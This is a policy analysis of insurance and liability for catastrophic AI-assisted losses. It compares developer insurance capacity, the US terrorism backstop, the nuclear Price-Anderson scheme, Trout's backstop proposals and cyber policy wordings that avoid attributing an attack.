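American law has no general act-of-war defense for AI developers, so they must rely on ordinary causation rules. That could change if legislators copied nuclear liability law. Cristian Trout, who works at the AI insurer AIUC, has proposed strict but limited liability for a narrow group of catastrophic AI accidents, with the developer as the only liable party. Under such a law, victims would not have to prove negligence. But if it also copied the war exception in nuclear law, victims of a wartime attack could lose both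 their insurance and their claim against the developer.

### Could the developers pay?

Developers' reported insurance is small next to the losses that worry insurers. OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although sources disputed the figure, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), which summarized Financial Times reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. Insurance can fall short, as it did when Anthropic's policies did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The IPO filing also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to reimburse others without an upper limit.

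Buying more insurance would help only up to a point. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover. Anthropic warns in its filing that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident. PYMNTS reports that AIUC's researchers put the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at about $100 billion, though some in the industry regard such warnings as part of a campaign to sell AI insurance. The table compares these amounts, assuming that the developer is liable for the whole loss and no exclusion applies.

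| Loss | Size | Share that $300 million of cover would pay | Share that $20 billion of cover would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer | $400 million | 75% | 100% |
| An attack as costly as NotPetya | $10 billion | 3% | 100% |
| AIUC's AI catastrophe | $100 billion | 0.3% | 20% |
| The same loss at 1,000 manufacturers | $400 billion | Under 0.1% | 5% |

Exclusions could reduce the shares in the last two columns to zero. Trout thinks it "all but guaranteed" that developers' existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. A state's AI-assisted attack on a power grid might fall under both the war and infrastructure exclusions.

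If insurers do not pay, a developer still has its own assets. In 2025, Trout thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a sudden $20 billion liability, while many startups would go bankrupt. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic because they might be able to raise more money. He put Anthropic's yearly revenue at about $2 billion, but it took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, and its November share offering valued it at well over $1 trillion, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic could probably survive a $20 billion judgment. Whether it could survive a $100 billion judgment is more doubtful, because a disaster on that scale might scare off the investors whose money it would need.

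*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes strict liability for some AI harms and wider use of punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, to deal with risks too large to insure. A developer would pay extra in cases it can afford, because it could not pay after the worst ones. This might make developers more careful, but it would not create a fund for the victims of a catastrophe.

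Many possible defendants have far less money than Anthropic. A small company that deployed an agent carelessly may have a few million dollars of insurance cover, and an open-weight model may come from a university or a startup with almost no assets. Even if a court held the developer of the free framework ARTEX responsible for the attacks on South Korean banks, the banks would be unlikely to collect much.

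## Public backstops and cover that does not depend on attribution

The New Jersey manufacturer could not rely on its insurers or a lawsuit to cover its losses after a grave state attack. A government can fill some of that gap with a backstop, a public scheme that pays part of insured losses above a set level. The American backstop for terrorism is the obvious candidate, because it already applies to most commercial insurance and an official decides whether an attack qualifies, without a trial. Insurers can also sell cover that pays the same amount whoever caused the damage.

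### How the terrorism backstop works

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in 2002, after insurers responded to September 11 by excluding terrorism. Bank loans often required the missing cover, so its disappearance held up construction projects and grounded airlines, according to Trout and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The Act works in four steps:

- Insurers must offer commercial customers terrorism cover on much the same terms as their other cover. Customers may turn it down.
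- After an attack, the Secretary of the Treasury decides whether to certify it as an act of terrorism.
- If insured losses from certified acts exceed $200 million in a year, each insurer first pays a deductible of 20 percent of its previous year's premiums from the kinds of insurance the Act covers. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest.
- The Treasury later recovers some or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial policies.

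Suppose an insurer collected $500 million in premiums last year and owes $150 million after a large certified attack. It bears the first $100 million and a fifth of the remaining $50 million, and the government pays the other $40 million.

The Secretary can certify an act only if it was violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure and caused damage in the United States, with a few exceptions such as attacks on American aircraft. Someone must have committed it to coerce American civilians or to influence the US government by coercion, and insured losses must exceed $5 million. The Secretary may not certify an act that is part of a war declared by Congress, except for workers' compensation. Congress has not declared war since 1942, so this rule does not prevent certification of acts in an undeclared conflict like the one with Iran.

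The scheme stops at $100 billion of insured losses a year. Above that, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything, and policyholders share the shortfall. If 1,000 manufacturers had $200 billion of valid claims, certification would halve what they could collect, though they might still recover more than they would from insolvent insurers.

The Act expires at the end of 2027. In June, the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it through 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The Senate passed its own seven-year extension on 28 September, but the two bills "differ on key thresholds" (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). The House planned to vote on terrorism insurance again in the week of 7 December, according to Newsroom America. The House bill, printed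 in the Congressional Record (2026), raises the minimum loss to $10 million from 2029 and sets deadlines for certification, but doesn't otherwise change which attacks qualify.

### Which AI-assisted losses it would reach

Congress designed the Act for attacks such as bombings and hijackings. In 2025 GAO concluded that it could in theory apply to cyberterrorism but that many cyberattacks might not qualify. According to Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, they may not be violent or dangerous, their purpose may be unclear, and the damage may occur outside the places the Act covers. The table applies the Act's tests to a very large AI-assisted attack on American companies whose cyber policies contain LMA5567A, the most widely used Lloyd's market exclusion.

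| Who was responsible | Could the Treasury certify it? | Does the cyber policy pay? | Would federal money support the cyber insurer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state trying to coerce the United States | Probably | No, if the insurer proves the state's role | No |
| A terrorist group with no state behind it | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals who wanted money | No | Yes | No |
| An AI agent acting without instruction | No | Yes | No |

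The first row is the most awkward because the Act would apply to an undeclared war that the policy excludes, but the government reimburses insurers only for claims they owe. LMA5567A removes cover for grave state cyber operations whether or not they are terrorism, so it probably complies with the duty to offer terrorism cover on ordinary terms. Even if the event were certified as an act of terrorism, the manufacturer would still receive nothing under its cyber policy. The federal share could at most help the property insurer pay for the $50 million fire. The Act does not apply to professional liability insurance.

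The test of intent would exclude many state attacks anyway. The attackers behind NotPetya seem to have been aiming at Ukraine. The attack on Stryker comes closer to meeting the test, because the hackers presented it as a reply to assaults on Iran, but revenge is not necessarily an attempt to change American policy. Hemenway (2026) wrote in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* in late September, six months after the Stryker attack, that no certified act had ever triggered the federal program.

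Policies pay for losses from criminal attacks and AI accidents, but accumulation is a problem because insurers get no federal help however many claims arrive at once.

### An official's decision in place of proof

The Secretary's decision is final, and no court can review it. This has advantages over litigating war exclusions. One decision applies to every insurer and policyholder, whereas an insurer relying on LMA5567A might have to prove the same attribution in many separate cases. The Secretary can also use intercepted messages that no insurer could obtain, and doesn't have to name a state. But it is hard to know what attackers wanted without knowing who they were, so the Act moves much of the attribution problem from a judge to an official.

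Neither policyholders nor insurers can appeal the Secretary's decision. Britain's equivalent scheme, Pool Re, also depends on a Treasury certificate, but insurers can challenge a refusal before a tribunal. Since 2018 Pool Re has covered physical damage that terrorists cause by hacking, though not the loss of data itself.

An official may also avoid deciding. The Treasury never announced whether the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing qualified. Under the House bill, it would have to publish a notice within 30 days of starting a review and decide within 90 days after that. It could extend the review until a year after the damage, and an act it had not certified by then could never qualify. A year would have been enough for NotPetya, which the White House attributed to Russia in under eight months. The deadline would not help where the evidence takes years to emerge, and a reluctant government could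 refuse certification by letting it pass.

The government will quite likely be reluctant to certify an attack, since certification commits public money and concedes that the attack succeeded. Certification could also hurt the victims, because cyber insurers could cite an announcement that named a state to deny claims. GAO suggested that any federal response to cyberterrorism might need to be a separate program with clearer triggers and security requirements for the companies that benefit.

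### The nuclear model

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 organized compensation for nuclear accidents at a time when insurers would not cover reactors adequately. Trout and colleagues describe three layers:

1. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million.
2. The nuclear industry collectively pays up to about $13 billion more. Reactor operators contribute only after an accident, and with about 95 reactors the maximum is roughly $137 million for each.
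3. The government is responsible for the rest.

The third layer is less definite than the others because the Act does not promise a sum. It limits the industry's liability to the first two layers and commits Congress to decide what else to do. No accident has reached the second layer. Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

A victim of a nuclear accident can claim against the operator's cover whether the operator, a supplier or a contractor was at fault. The scheme therefore mostly avoids disputes about who caused the release, though it excludes acts of war. It also gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, since all of them would pay for one company's accident.

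An AI version would be harder to build. Instruments can detect a release of radiation and trace it to a plant, but AI's part in a loss is often disputed. Far fewer companies would also share the cost. If five frontier developers had to supply $13 billion, each would owe $2.6 billion.

### Three proposals for AI

Cristian Trout, who works for the AI insurer AIUC, wrote two of the three proposals that follow this model most closely and was the lead author of the third, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Agreement among these proposals is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

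In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposed that the government insure developers directly. Anyone using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how harmful various disasters would be, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely they were.

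Developers have a reason to understate the danger. Trout proposes scoring answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays respondents more when their answer is more common than the group predicted. If respondents expect 20 percent of the group to choose an answer and 30 percent do, the method rewards those who chose it. In theory, honesty earns the best expected score if most other respondents are honest. Trout would also have independent experts outnumber developers, and might ignore a developer's estimates when setting that developer's fee.

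The method can reward honest opinions, but it can't make them correct, and he accepts that it needs more testing. He also concedes that the government could not pay after a disaster that threatened human existence. The fees would still be useful beforehand, because they would make dangerous training more expensive and could fund safety research. To support research that many developers value, his formula would add $12 million of public money to a project if four developers gave it $1 million each, but nothing if a single developer gave it $4 million.

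In his 2025 article, Trout preferred compulsory private insurance. He compared two versions:

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and users of AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many, mostly small | Named catastrophes |
| Cover required | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | None for infrastructure failure, or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
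| A developer's own insurance subsidiary | Allowed | Barred |

He thinks the broad version would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest companies would insure themselves. Under the narrow version, ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell much more than $500 million of cover. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and threaten to make insurance companies form a joint pool if the developers did not. Nuclear operators have such a mutual, and Trout argues that its members have a reason to monitor one another and share safety research because they pay for one another's accidents.

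Trout answers the objection that nobody can price these risks by arguing that insurers can still set rough prices and demand precautions, and that government would struggle with pricing too. He accepts as a serious concern that private rules might displace public ones, but thinks the two can reinforce each other. A mutual with only a handful of members would also spread risk poorly. His list of exclusions to ban does not mention war, so legislators would have to decide whether the compulsory cover would pay out after an attack by a state.

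*Underwriting the Agent Economy* combines these ideas. Insurers and an industry mutual would bear the first losses from an AI catastrophe, investors might take some through catastrophe bonds, and the government would pay the excess. Catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens, provide only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market, so most of the money would have to come from elsewhere. The main argument for involving the government is that it cannot credibly promise not to rescue victims or vital industries. In September 2025, for example, the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to Jaguar Land Rover after a cyberattack stopped its factories. A government that commits itself in advance can charge for its support and require better security.

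The usual objection to any backstop is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism program "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. Insurers pay nothing in advance for the federal guarantee, although surcharges may later repay what the government spends. According to Hermann, a House committee voted 49 to 2 against an amendment that would have cut the government's share to 70 percent and ordered a study of an annual charge. The nuclear scheme did charge fees, but Trout's 2024 paper notes that they depended on a plant's maximum power, so a careful operator paid as much as a careless one with a plant of the same capacity. Fees based on risk would reduce moral hazard, but they are the hardest part of a backstop to design.

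These proposals would also require some attribution. They rely on making developers strictly liable, so a victim would not have to identify the attacker or show that the developer was careless, but would have to show whose model did the damage. That could be just as difficult when the attacker used a reseller or ran an open-weight model.

### Estimating the losses first

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) make a more modest proposal. They want the government to copy the terrorism program's annual exercise, which compensates nobody. The Treasury describes an imaginary attack, and insurers estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Most insurers must take part, and the whole program costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

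AI catastrophes could spread further than any of these scenarios, but even imprecise estimates would help, because insurers have been hurt most by dangers they had not considered. Trout's review of past catastrophes found that insurers priced recognized risks, such as nuclear accidents, fairly well, but not terrorism before 2001. Modeling AI catastrophes could also show whether insurers have together promised more than they can pay. One modeled attack on nuclear plants would cause over $240 billion in losses, more than twice the terrorism program's cap.

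### Policies that do not ask who did it

Even without legislation, insurers can reduce the need for attribution. Lloyd's Type 5 clauses depend instead on whether a state responded with force and whether infrastructure failed widely. However, a government that responds with force has already decided who attacked it, perhaps wrongly, and the policyholder cannot challenge that decision. The government might also respond in secret, or months after the insurer has paid.

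The infrastructure test does not depend on who the attacker was, but it also removes cover after criminal attacks and accidents, which LMA5567A leaves insured. A limit on what an insurer pays for any widespread event works similarly. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what the New Jersey manufacturer's cyber insurer would pay toward the manufacturer's $250 million of computer losses if the same attack hit 1,000 companies. The second row assumes that $200 million of the loss came from a failed power grid and that no state responded with force.

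| Wording | Criminals | State | Private AI agent | Nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMA5567A | 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Type 5 with an infrastructure exclusion | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| $120 million limit for a widespread event | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

If there is a one in five chance that the insurer can prove a state's role, a policy with LMA5567A pays $120 million on average, the same as the event limit, so the limit doesn't reduce the average gap in cover. But both sides benefit from the certainty. The company always receives a payment, the insurers' largest possible bill across the 1,000 companies falls from $150 billion to $120 billion, and the parties avoid years of argument over whether Russia was responsible. Insurers may set the limit much lower, which would widen the gap, and the parties could still dispute how many companies must be affected for an event to count as widespread.

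Index insurance pays a fixed amount when a measurement crosses a threshold. A policy might pay $1 million for every hour that a named cloud service is down, whether spies, criminals or a faulty AI agent caused the outage. The payment may be much larger or smaller than the company's loss, a risk that insurers call basis risk.

Separately sold war cover is the only one of these options that directly adds money after a state attack. A company with both war cover and an ordinary policy needs attribution only to decide which insurer pays, as in the Pan Am case. But marine war policies usually end automatically if war breaks out between any two of Britain, the United States, France, Russia and China, and insurers can cancel them at short notice. Cyber insurers would probably want similar terms, which would leave the largest losses to governments.

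Airlines' insurers also use a standard clause to deal with the delay. If the ordinary insurer and the war insurer agree that one of them owes the money but not which, each pays half and they settle the difference later. Under such a clause, if the manufacturer had $150 million of ordinary cyber cover and $150 million of matching war cover, it would receive $75 million from each while the insurers argued about the attacker. The clause would not help if the two policies left a gap between them, because each insurer could then say that neither owed anything.
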